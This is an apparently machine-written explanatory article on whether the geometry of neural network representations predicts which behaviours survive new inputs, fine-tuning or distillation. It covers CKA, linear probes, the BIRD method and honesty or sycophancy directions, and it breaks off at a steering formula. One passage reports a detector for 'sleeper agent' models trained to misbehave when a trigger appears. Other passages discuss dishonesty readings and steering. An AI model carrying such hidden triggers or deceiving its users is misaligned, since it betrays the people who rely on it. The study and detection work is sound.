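# Can the geometry of internal representations predict which behavioural properties a model will carry over?

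## What it means for a behaviour to carry over, and how geometry is measured

A neural network converts every input into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. Similar inputs tend to get similar lists, so a collection of inputs has a shape, with some inputs close together, some far apart, and some along a line. This shape is the geometry of the network's internal representations. Some researchers think it can predict which of a model's general tendencies, such as robustness to corrupted images, honesty, or flattery, will persist when the model receives new inputs, when someone trains it further, or when a second model learns from it. Others think the geometry is mostly irrelevant.

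Suppose an engineer has trained an image classifier to cope with noise, blur, fog and compression, and now needs to retrain it on clean photographs of new categories. She would like to know beforehand whether the robustness will last. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained ResNet18, a common image network, to withstand 15 kinds of corruption on the ten-category dataset CIFAR-10, then trained it further on clean images from the hundred-category CIFAR-100. They tested it on clean and corrupted images together, with four kinds of corruption that neither stage of training had included. Averaged over three runs, it classified 51.95% of the images correctly, compared with 52.03% for a ResNet18 trained from scratch on the clean CIFAR-100 images, so the earlier robustness training did not improve accuracy on this test.

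After the same treatment, however, the deeper network DenseNet169 scored 1.3 points higher than its counterpart trained from scratch. The engineer therefore can't assume that robustness always disappears, and a measurement that distinguished such cases beforehand would be useful.

### Layers, activations and probes

A network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations, and the full list is that layer's representation of the input. In layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the list has 896 entries, so each input is a point in a space with 896 axes, and a thousand inputs form a cloud of points.

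Researchers write the cloud as a matrix, with one row for each input and one column for each activation. Han (2026) points out in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* that this matrix is defined only relative to the chosen inputs. This matters for forecasting because an engineer can measure the geometry only on images she already has.

The simplest tool for examining a layer is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced for general use in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They freeze the network, collect one layer's activations $h$, and train only $W$ and $b$ in a simple classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the activations for each category and turns the sums into probabilities. On ResNet-50, a larger relative of the engineer's network, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified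 99% of images. The error fell at almost every step through the network, reaching 31% after the last block.

A straight cut through the cloud separates the categories more easily in deeper layers. These layers can't hold more information about the image than the pixels do, since the network computes them from the pixels. The easier separation need not come from training. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe error dropped from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

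### Three senses of carrying over

In the simplest sense, a behaviour carries over when a model still shows it on new inputs, with its weights fixed. Researchers call inputs out-of-distribution when they differ systematically from the training inputs. The difference can be as mild as a new kind of blur on familiar categories, or as large as categories the model has never had to name. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case of new categories. A network has no output for a category it was never given, so researchers usually have to do a little training, fitting a linear probe on the network's frozen activations, before they can score it.

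A behaviour can also carry over when the same model is trained further. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new data, usually allowing all its weights to change. Training on clean photographs neither penalises nor rewards robustness, so the weights can drift away from whatever produced it. The cautious alternative is to freeze the network and train only a new final classifier, which is a linear probe used as the model's working classifier. When Pogoncheff and Beyeler did this with the robust ResNet18, accuracy on the mixed test fell sharply to 16.93%.

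That figure probably doesn't show a total loss of robustness. The frozen network scored 19.07% on clean images alone, and adding the corrupted images lowered its score by about 2 points. The fully fine-tuned network scored 76.15% on clean images and lost about 24 points. The frozen network therefore kept 89% of its clean accuracy, while the fine-tuned one kept 68%. The robustness most likely carried over, but to a classifier that could barely tell the hundred categories apart. A behavioural property is a tendency across many inputs, distinct from skill at the task, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two.

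A compromise between the two procedures first trains the new classifier on the frozen network, then fine-tunes everything. With ResNet18, this ended 1.4 points below training from scratch when moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but 3.1 points above it when moving from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet, a harder set of images. The starting data, the new data and the procedure all affect what carries over.

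In the last sense, a behaviour carries over from one model to another. In distillation, a student model is trained to match a teacher model's output probabilities or, in later forms of the method, its activations or the similarities among them. The student has its own weights rather than the teacher's, and may differ from it in size and design, so whatever carries over has to pass through the training signal.

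Success in one of these senses is weak evidence for the others. A classifier might stay accurate on images with a kind of blur it never trained on, and still lose that accuracy within a few hours of fine-tuning.

### Pairwise structure

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the matrices of activations that two networks produce on the same $n$ inputs, or that one network produces on them before and after fine-tuning. Both matrices are centred by subtracting each column's mean.

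One way to describe the geometry is to record how similar each input's representation is to every other's, rather than the individual activations. The Gram matrix $XX^\top$ does this with a row and a column for every input, where each entry is the dot product of two representations. The dot product is positive when the representations point in similar directions from the centre, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The matrix's size depends only on the number of inputs, which makes layers of different widths comparable.

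Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed the usual score for comparing two such structures, centred kernel alignment or CKA. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The norms in the denominator are not squared, although Pogoncheff and Beyeler print them squared, presumably by mistake. With their formula, an arrangement would not generally score 1 even against itself. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, with each matrix treated as a single long vector. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

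Four inputs and two activations are enough to see how it behaves.

| Input | Original | Turned by 90° | First coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

Between the original and turned versions, the squared difference in coordinates is 2 for each input and 8 in total, the same as for two uncorrelated sets of coordinates of this size. In both versions, A is opposite B, C is opposite D, and the two pairs are at right angles. CKA depends only on these relationships. The entries of $Y^\top X$ are 0, −2, 2 and 0, so the numerator is 8. Each norm in the denominator is $\sqrt 8$, so the score is 1. Han applied a random rotation to real activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The squared difference was about 700,000 per input, and CKA stayed at 1 to machine precision.

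If we keep only the first coordinate, the numerator becomes 4, the norms become $\sqrt 8$ and 2, and CKA is $4/(2\sqrt 8)$, or about 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees. The score drops because inputs C and D now have the same representation.

The drop in CKA to 0.71 does not determine whether the smaller representation can still support the model's behaviour. It can if the behaviour depended on telling A from B, but not if it depended on telling C from D, because the smaller representation has lost that distinction.

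CKA can be even more misleading. If we shrink the second coordinate in the original, so that C and D lie at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), and then delete it, C and D again become identical, yet CKA between the shrunken original and what remains is above 0.9999. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA weights each axis of the cloud by how much the inputs vary along it, so axes with little variation barely affect the score. A behaviour that depends on such an axis could therefore vanish with little change in CKA.

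They built the score to ignore rotation and uniform enlargement of a cloud because these leave the relative distances between inputs unchanged. They argue that the score should register stretching along one axis, partly because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to learn first along the axes with the most variation. An index that ignored every reversible linear change would also be useless once a layer has at least as many activations as there are inputs, because it would give the same score to every pair of representations in which no input is a linear combination of the others.

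Like pairwise structure, measures of dimension and spread don't change under rotation. The participation ratio, which Chou and colleagues include among their candidates, estimates how many dimensions a cloud of points effectively occupies. It is 2 for the four original points and 1 after the deletion.

### Directions

The other description picks out a line in activation space along which some property grows stronger or weaker. The usual recipe needs two sets of inputs, one where the behaviour is present and one where it is absent. Take the mean activations of each set at some layer, $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$, and subtract:

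$$v=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}.$$

Researchers score a new input with activations $h$ by projecting $h$ onto the direction, using the dot product $v^\top h$. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls $v$ the mass-mean direction and notes that paired examples are useful because, if the two members of a pair differ only in the behaviour, the subtraction cancels everything else. For language models, the researcher must also choose which position in the text to take activations from. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one) and rescales the direction to unit length.

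Suppose inputs A and C show the behaviour and B and D do not. In the original coordinates, the means of the two groups are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the direction between them is (1, 1). The projections onto this direction are 1 for A and C and −1 for B and D, so it separates the two groups perfectly.

The same direction fails on the turned version. A and D score 1 while B and C score −1, so the projection carries no information about the behaviour. Recomputing the difference of means gives (−1, 1), which separates the inputs as well as before. A direction belongs to one coordinate frame, so someone who applies it to another model, or to the same model after heavy fine-tuning, has to check that the frame hasn't moved. CKA couldn't detect the change here because it is designed to be invariant to rotation.

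The weights of a trained linear probe also give a direction, which may differ from the one found by subtraction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that subtraction uses only the centres of the two sets, while a probe trains on every example and can separate the sets better when the centres are a poor guide to where they divide. So "the honesty direction" of a model is shorthand for the direction that one method finds from one set of examples at one layer.

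### Reading, forecasting and causing

Researchers make three kinds of claim with these tools, and they need different evidence.

Reading means detecting a property already present in a model's activations, as a probe does when it separates honest from dishonest statements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, describes a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears in its input. The detector was the difference between mean activations on the two sides of simple contrast pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector scored above 99% at telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones, where chance is 50%.

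The survey stresses that even when a probe scores well, later layers may never use the information it finds. It also recommends retraining the probe on random labels to see how much of the score comes from the probe's own flexibility.

Forecasting means predicting behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Chou and colleagues borrow the medical distinction between diagnosis, which identifies a present condition, and prognosis, which estimates a future risk. They compute their markers only from data similar to the training data and use them to predict failure on new classes. Such a marker can be predictive before anyone understands why, as cholesterol was for heart disease.

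In machine learning, "prediction" can also mean any output of a model, which causes some confusion here. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) insists on the scientific meaning, an expectation that a test could contradict, and argues that a prediction from geometry must therefore name a specific quantity. The angle between two subspaces, the dimension of a point cloud and the distance between two concepts each imply something different about where a model will fail.

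To make a real forecast, the engineer would compute the quantity on the robust ten-category classifier, write down what it implies for the hundred categories, then fine-tune and check the result. Little of the existing evidence has this form. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations of internal early-warning signs are retrospective: researchers study a finished model, derive a measure from what they find, and apply it to saved copies from earlier in training. Researchers who choose a measure this way already know the outcome it should predict. The measure may still be valid, but we should be less confident that it will work on the next model.

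Causing means changing the representation and watching the behaviour. One can add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, which researchers call steering, or take the direction away. To remove a direction $w$ from an activation vector $h$, subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

In the four-input example, removing the direction (1, 1) moves A and D to (0.5, −0.5), and B and C to (−0.5, 0.5). Each input with the behaviour now coincides with one without it, so no later layer can produce different outputs for them. If removing a direction from a real model eliminates the behaviour, that is evidence that the model was using the direction. It is weaker evidence against this if the behaviour survives, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

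*Representation Engineering* (2023), an early and influential programme in this area, treats reading representations and controlling them as separate tasks. Neither task settles whether geometry can predict which behaviours will carry over. Adding a direction to a model's activations may make it flatter users, but that direction may still be useless for predicting which training data will produce flattery. A marker could also predict a behaviour well without causing it, if the same feature of training produces both.

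There are three competing views of what the geometry can predict. Pogoncheff and Beyeler's working hypothesis is that behavioural properties lie in the pairwise structure of representations, so a student trained to copy a teacher's structure, as in their BIRD method, should also acquire the teacher's robustness. A second view, which descends from *Representation Engineering*, is that each property has its own direction, and that a model's position along that direction, or its movement along it during training, predicts which traits the model will display. Han holds that only the output function carries over, because the next layer can undo a rotation of the representation and leave every output unchanged.

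## The view that behaviour lies in the pairwise structure of representations

Pogoncheff and Beyeler accept that outputs and directions also carry behaviour. They add that a second network can copy the pairwise structure even if it has a different design, task and set of training images. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers had tried a version with an animal's brain as the teacher.

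### Copying the visual cortex

People can recognise objects through noise that makes image classifiers much less accurate. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, proposed that an image network might gain some of this tolerance if its representations of images were arranged more like those in an animal's visual cortex. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input. Each photograph then had a list of neural responses, much like a layer's activations. For every pair of photographs, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two centred lists.

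Mouse neurons respond erratically. Similarities from single viewings correlated at only 0.39 with those from repeated viewings, so the team trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses and took the similarities from its predictions, which correlated at 0.73. They then trained a ResNet18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images with an extra term in its loss, the quantity that training minimises:

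$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\left[\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij}-\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{neural}}_{ij}\right]^2.$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between photographs $i$ and $j$, in the classifier's layers or in the mouse data, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The function arctanh spreads out similarities close to 1 or −1. Li and colleagues note that this penalty behaves much like CKA for more moderate similarities.

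Under the heaviest noise tested, the network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for a ResNet18 trained without the mouse term, though it lost a little accuracy on clean images. Training with a shuffled version of the mouse similarities also improved robustness somewhat, as did using similarities from a layer of VGG19, an image network, that earlier work had found to resemble V1. Both helped less than the real mouse similarities, so the particular arrangement mattered. Similarities computed directly from the noisy recordings did not give the same improvement. The similarities that worked best therefore came from an artificial network fitted to mouse neurons, which makes the experiment close to ordinary distillation.

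In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) later trained one network both to classify images and to predict the responses of neurons in macaque V1. It became more robust to 9 of 14 kinds of image corruption. Because the network learned to predict responses and not to match similarities, the result supports the value of brain-like representations in general more than that of pairwise structure.

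Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, used CKA to match a network to the inferior temporal cortex, a later area that responds to whole objects. The network became more robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to cause a mistake. It also behaved more like people, and its match to the cortex improved even for animals and images left out of training. The reverse seems to hold as well, since *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that more robust networks also tended to match V1 better.

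It is less clear that the brain contributes anything special. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) found that the V1 similarities used in this line of work correlate at 0.83 with similarities computed directly from the pixels, and proposed using the pixels instead. A network that keeps images with similar pixels close together would resist mild noise, because such noise changes each pixel only a little. This explanation weakens the claim that animal recordings are valuable, but it is mostly compatible with the pairwise view, because pixel similarity is also pairwise.

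The most recent test, *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), found much smaller benefits. They matched a small network, CORnet-Z, to macaque recordings from V1, the inferior temporal cortex and V4, which lies between them. They then tested it on 19 kinds of corruption, with ten runs per condition. One matching method, based on correlations, produced significant gains on only two kinds, pixelation and JPEG compression, and only when they matched the inferior temporal cortex alone. When they matched all three areas, the network improved on four, two or no kinds of corruption, depending on the loss.

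Jain and colleagues also describe an earlier finding by Federer's group that random numbers with statistics similar to the V1 data improved a network about as much as the data did. That finding was about classification accuracy and tolerance of wrong training labels, while the shuffled comparison in the mouse experiment was about noisy images, so the finding doesn't overturn that comparison. The 2026 test also didn't compare similarity matrices the way the mouse experiment did. Still, a reader who knew only about the jump from 20% to 50% would expect far too much from matching a network to a brain.

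Recordings also exist only for images an animal has seen. An artificial teacher can represent any image, including the student's own training images, and its activations don't need denoising.

### Do robust networks have anything in common to copy?

*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) provides some evidence that robust networks share part of their geometry, at least for images that are very close together. If every robust network arranged images in its own way, a student would have little reason to copy any one of them.

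They took a range of pretrained image networks and fitted a linear map from one layer of each to brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The scans covered regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The networks predicted the scans about equally well. The researchers then asked which small changes to a photograph would most alter each network's predicted brain response.

For a small change $\delta$ to the pixels, the predicted response changes by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how fast each response changes with each pixel. The squared distance between the responses to the original and altered photographs is therefore

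$$\lVert J\delta\rVert^2=\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta.$$

A rotation $Q$ of the responses turns $J$ into $QJ$ but leaves $J^\top J$ unchanged, because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. The most sensitive directions in pixel space are therefore part of the pairwise structure, for pairs of an image and a slightly altered copy. Directions in activation space, however, change under rotation.

The cosine between the most sensitive directions of two ordinary networks was near zero, and a change that strongly affected one network usually had little effect on another. Networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks overlapped more with one another, though only partly. Their sensitive directions were also visually meaningful. Altering a photograph to raise the response that such a network predicted for a face region made the photograph look more like a face, while the equivalent alteration for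 an ordinary network looked like faint noise.

McNeal and Ratan Murty's robust networks were all ResNet-50s, trained against adversarial attacks to different degrees, whereas the ordinary networks had many architectures. Some of the extra overlap could therefore come from the shared architecture rather than the robust training. Separating the two explanations would require robust networks with several architectures.

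### How BIRD copies the structure

BIRD begins with two trained networks. The teacher has learned to withstand 15 kinds of corruption on one dataset, and its weights then stay frozen. The student is accurate on clean images from another dataset but is not robust.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler next chose one layer in each network. They scored several candidates on how well a linear probe could read the categories from the layer and how well the layer's individual activations still predicted the categories when the images were corrupted. They rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the layer with the highest average. Layers between the middle and the end of a network worked best, and results were only slightly worse a few layers away.

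The second measurement uses corrupted images from the student's dataset, so the choice of layer depended on corrupted images even though the training did not. Nearby layers performed about as well, so this probably didn't inflate the results much.

Training then uses only the student's clean images. Each batch $B$ passes through both networks, giving the teacher's activations $u(B)$ and the student's activations $v(B)$ at the chosen layers. The student's weights change to reduce

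$$\alpha\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\bigl[1-\mathrm{CKA}(u(B),v(B))\bigr],$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two parts. The teacher never labels these images. A teacher trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, which are vehicles and animals, has no name for an orchid, but it still produces activations for a picture of one, and those activations lie closer to some pictures than to others. The student learns to reproduce these relations while it keeps learning its own categories.

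The batch has to be fairly large. Pogoncheff and Beyeler obtained some benefit with 32 or 64 images and clearly more with 128. A batch of 32 contains 496 pairs and a batch of 128 contains 8,128, so the larger batch captures much more of the pairwise structure. Saha, Bialkowski and Khalifa (2022) had already used CKA as a training signal for distillation in *Distilling Representational Similarity using Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA)*. BIRD added the attempt to move a behaviour between networks with different tasks.

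It may seem odd that clean images could teach a student to cope with noise. A small example shows how they could. Imagine four clean images that differ in shape ($+1$ or $-1$) and in fine texture ($+1$ or $-1$), with each combination appearing once. Noise scrambles the texture and leaves the shape alone. The robust teacher represents only the shape, and the student represents both, with its texture coordinate multiplied by a weight $w$. The CKA between them is

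$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+w^4}}.$$

When $w=1$, CKA is 0.71 and BIRD's penalty is 0.29. The penalty falls to 0.03 at $w=0.5$ and to zero at $w=0$. The student can therefore reduce the penalty by representing texture more weakly, which makes it less sensitive to noise even though it was never trained on noisy images.

The example also shows how the method can fail. If shape and texture always went together in the clean images, a student that represented only texture would have exactly the same pairwise structure as the teacher. CKA would be 1, but the student would remain fragile. So the student's images have to vary in ways that separate robust features from fragile ones.

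The other difficulty is that CKA is insensitive to axes with little variation. At $w=0.3$ the penalty is only 0.004, so training barely pushes the student to remove the remaining texture, which a later layer could still amplify.

### Results in image classifiers

The tests used the same mix of clean and corrupted images as the fine-tuning experiments. The four held-out corruptions were speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. Some of these closely resemble corruptions among the 15 used in training, which included Gaussian noise and several kinds of blur, so the held-out set was not wholly unfamiliar.

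The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, averaged over three runs. TIN stands for TinyImageNet. In activation matching, a learned linear map predicts the teacher's activations from the student's, and the student learns to make that prediction accurate. Learning without forgetting starts from the robust network and fine-tunes it on the new dataset, with a penalty for changing its last-layer activations.

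| Network | Datasets | From scratch | Activation matching | Learning without forgetting | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 51.31 | 51.53 | 52.21 | 54.77 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 to TIN | 20.74 | 21.27 | 20.52 | 24.11 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 to TIN | 20.74 | 21.26 | 23.18 | 25.03 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 52.03 | 52.20 | 55.42 | 57.39 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 to TIN | 20.56 | 20.92 | 22.17 | 23.60 |
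| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 to TIN | 20.56 | 20.71 | 24.48 | 24.49 |
| DenseNet169 | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 54.51 | 54.92 | 56.92 | 59.04 |
| DenseNet169 | CIFAR-10 to TIN | 22.59 | 22.69 | 24.14 | 25.25 |
| DenseNet169 | CIFAR-100 to TIN | 22.59 | 22.75 | 26.14 | 27.46 |

BIRD improved on training from scratch in all nine cases, by 2.7 to 5.4 percentage points. The engineer with the robust ResNet18, who had gained nothing from ordinary fine-tuning, gained 5.4 points. Most CIFAR-100 categories improved, so the gains don't seem to depend on a few that happen to resemble the teacher's categories.

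Pogoncheff and Beyeler report in their abstract a relative improvement of up to 18% over the next strongest method. In these nine cases, BIRD's largest lead over the next best method was 2.8 percentage points. For ResNet18 moving from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet, its lead was only 0.01 points, effectively a tie.

The comparison with activation matching is the best evidence for the pairwise view. Both methods used the same teacher and layers, and both gave the student additional training, but activation matching gained at most half a point over training from scratch.

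The shape and texture example suggests why. The student already represents shape, so a linear map can predict the teacher's activations perfectly from shape alone, without using texture. The penalty is therefore zero from the start and changes nothing. CKA doesn't fit a map, and texture still affects it because texture makes some images less similar in the student's representations than in the teacher's. If this explanation is right, it matters how strongly the student represents each feature relative to the others, as well as whether it represents the feature at all.

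Unlike the mouse experiment, this comparison doesn't include a control teacher with shuffled similarities. That control matters because any extra penalty might make a network somewhat smoother and more tolerant of noise. But across 432 teacher–student pairs, the robustness of the teacher's features was the best single predictor of the student's result, which would be surprising if the content of the penalty didn't matter.

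A small teacher can also help a much larger student. Pogoncheff and Beyeler used a robust MobileNetV2 to teach students of ten designs on three pairs of datasets, and accuracy improved in all 30 cases, by 1.2 to 5.4 points. The largest student, ResNet152, has about 25 times as many parameters (learned weights) as the teacher. Its accuracy rose from 56.55% to 59.75% on CIFAR-100, and from 24.41% to 29.77% on TinyImageNet with a teacher trained on CIFAR-100.

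That is hard to explain if the student is copying the teacher's competence, because the teacher would be the weaker classifier on clean images. The choice of teacher still matters. DenseNet169 gained 2.0 points on CIFAR-100 from the MobileNetV2 teacher, but 4.5 in the main comparison.

### What the student loses, and what it never gains

BIRD lowered accuracy on clean images in all nine main cases, by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points. DenseNet169's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.21% to 75.48%, while its accuracy on the mixed test rose from 54.51% to 59.04%.

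The mixed test score reflects little of this 2.7-point loss on clean images. The test includes four corruptions at five levels of severity, along with the clean originals. If all 21 sets of images count equally, clean images make up less than 5% of the score. Accuracy on the corrupted images would then have risen from about 53.3% to 58.2%, a gain of 4.9 points. On those figures, BIRD would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 36% of the images were corrupted.

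Learning without forgetting loses less accuracy on clean images than BIRD does. It left DenseNet169 with 77.95% on them, almost what training from scratch achieved, and by the same calculation it would be more accurate than BIRD overall unless about half of the images were corrupted. It is probably the better choice when most images are clean. However, it requires a robust network of the same design as the one to be deployed, while BIRD can use a small robust network to improve a large one.

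To measure how much of the available robustness a student acquires, the researchers used performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Here $a$ is accuracy. The baseline is a network trained on clean images alone, and the ceiling is one trained directly on corrupted images from the student's own dataset. A PGR of 0% means that the transfer gave no improvement over the baseline, and 100% means that it worked as well as direct training.

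An online summary of Pogoncheff and Beyeler's conference paper gives BIRD's PGR as 31.8% from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and 22.4% from CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet, compared with 13.5% and 4.9% for learning without forgetting. These figures are probably averages over architectures or corruptions, because they don't match DenseNet169's mean accuracies, where learning without forgetting gained a little over half as much as BIRD.

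Either way, more than two thirds of the gap remained. The clean images may not separate robust features from fragile ones well enough, CKA may stop constraining training too early, or matching a single layer may not be enough. Part of the robustness may also lie outside the pairwise structure. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and only the last would count against the view.

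### Language models

The evidence from language models is thinner. In one experiment, GPT2-Small, an early language model, was trained on a question-answering task and then used as the teacher for a larger model, either GPT2-Medium or GPT2-Large. One method was ordinary distillation from the teacher's output probabilities, and the other added BIRD's penalty at the last layer. For this task, PGR measures how far the student gets from the teacher's accuracy towards the accuracy it reaches when trained on the correct answers.

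With BIRD, the reported PGR for GPT2-Large rose from 17.7% to 24.2% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 65.5% to 68.0% on Cosmos QA, which tests common-sense inference. GPT2-Medium's PGR on Cosmos QA fell from 47.0% to 42.8%. Neither method beat the small teacher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

These averages rest on three runs each, and the runs vary widely. For GPT2-Medium on SciQ, the ordinary method recovered 33%, 0% and 12% of the gap, while the version with BIRD recovered 0%, 28% and 27%. On Cosmos QA, the same student's recovery with BIRD ranged from 7% to 100%. The paper reports averages of 7.8% and 16.1% for GPT2-Medium on SciQ, but its individual runs average 15.2% and 18.1%. The corrected averages shrink the apparent benefit from about eight points to three, which is far too small to detect with such variable runs.

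Even a clear result would have shown little about behavioural properties, since answering science questions is a skill at a task.

The safety experiment comes closer. Pogoncheff and Beyeler combined BIRD with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The teacher was a small classifier trained to judge whether text is safe. BIRD's penalty pulled the student's pairwise structure towards the classifier's while the student learned from the preferences.

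The summary of Pogoncheff and Beyeler gives results for two small models. In SmolLM2-135M, the share of safe responses was 43.88% before training, 65.48% after DPO and 71.28% after DPO with BIRD. In the 360-million-parameter version, the shares were 47.63%, 86.57% and 88.37%. Most of the improvement in both models came from DPO. BIRD added 5.8 points in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one, although the larger model had less room to improve after DPO. BIRD reduced the share of unsafe responses that remained after DPO by 17% in the smaller model and 13% in the larger one.

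These gains are modest, but they concern a tendency people want to preserve, and they come from a teacher that doesn't generate text. It would be useful to know whether the advantage persists in models hundreds of times larger, and whether it survives later fine-tuning on unrelated data.

The safety result also doesn't depend on pairwise structure the way the image results seem to. If an ideal safety classifier places all safe texts at one point and all unsafe texts at another, its similarity matrix contains only the division between safe and unsafe. In a batch with equal numbers of each, with safe texts at $+1$ and unsafe texts at $-1$, every entry is $1$ for a pair with the same label and $-1$ for a pair with different labels. A student can reach a CKA of 1 with this teacher only if its own activations at the chosen layer also place all safe texts at one point and all unsafe texts at another.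 Copying the teacher's pairwise structure would then amount to giving the student a safety direction, along the line between those two points.

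## The view that behaviour lies in directions

A student model that copies an ideal safety classifier represents safe texts at one end of a line and unsafe texts at the other. Researchers who hold the directions view think a line like this is what matters for measuring and changing a property such as honesty. They think the rest of the arrangement of texts, such as whether a question about orchids lies near one about tax, has little to do with the behaviour.

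This view rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network represents each concept along its own direction. If it holds for character traits, a developer can use a few dozen examples and a subtraction to measure a trait and adjust it. She could also track the same measurement across versions of a model.

### Finding a direction for honesty

*Representation Engineering* takes its approach from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists explain thought through connections between individual neurons, and others through patterns of activity across populations of neurons. The paper applies the population approach to language models. Its procedure, linear artificial tomography, follows the steps of a brain-scanning study. Researchers give the language model a task, record its internal activity, and fit a simple model to the recordings.

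For honesty, they had the model process each true statement under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at each token, subtracted one set from the other, and used principal component analysis to find the line along which these differences varied most. Typically, 5 to 128 examples were enough.

To measure honesty in a new text, they projected its activations onto this direction. On held-out examples of the same kind, the projection distinguished honest from dishonest instructions more than 90% of the time. They also tested conversations in which the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to. In one, a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook must report his own grade. The dishonesty reading was higher when the model claimed a B+ instead of the true D−, but it also rose within the honest answer where the model mentioned the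 temptation to lie. A similar indicator for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. These directions seem to track the topic of lying or violence as well as the behaviour.

On TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, the option to which Llama-2-Chat 70B assigned the highest probability was right 29.9% of the time. When the researchers instead chose the option with the highest reading on a truthfulness direction, accuracy rose to between 66% and 70%. They concluded that the model represented the truth but didn't state it. For this model, that explains only part of the gap, because asking it to rate each option's truthfulness in words already gave 59.2% accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter version, however, asking in words gave 32.2% and the direction gave 55% to 59%, so its activations contained information that this kind of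 questioning didn't bring out.

### From reading to steering

A small example shows how the same vector can be used both to read a trait and to control it. The trait is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and all the numbers are invented. A model answers three questions from users who want praise for weak work, each once with an instruction to flatter and once with an instruction to be candid. One layer has just two activations, and we average each of them over each answer.

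| Question | Flattering answer | Candid answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | (1, 0) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (4, 5) | (0, 2) | (4, 3) |
| 3 | (4, 6) | (2, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Mean | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

The difference of means is $v=(3,4)$. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The average candid answer has a projection of 1.4 onto this direction, and the average flattering answer has a projection of 6.4. A new answer with activations $(3,3)$ has a projection of 4.2, slightly above the midpoint of 3.9, so we would read it as mildly flattering.

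To steer, we add a multiple of the vector while the model is writing:

$$h' = h+\alpha v.$$

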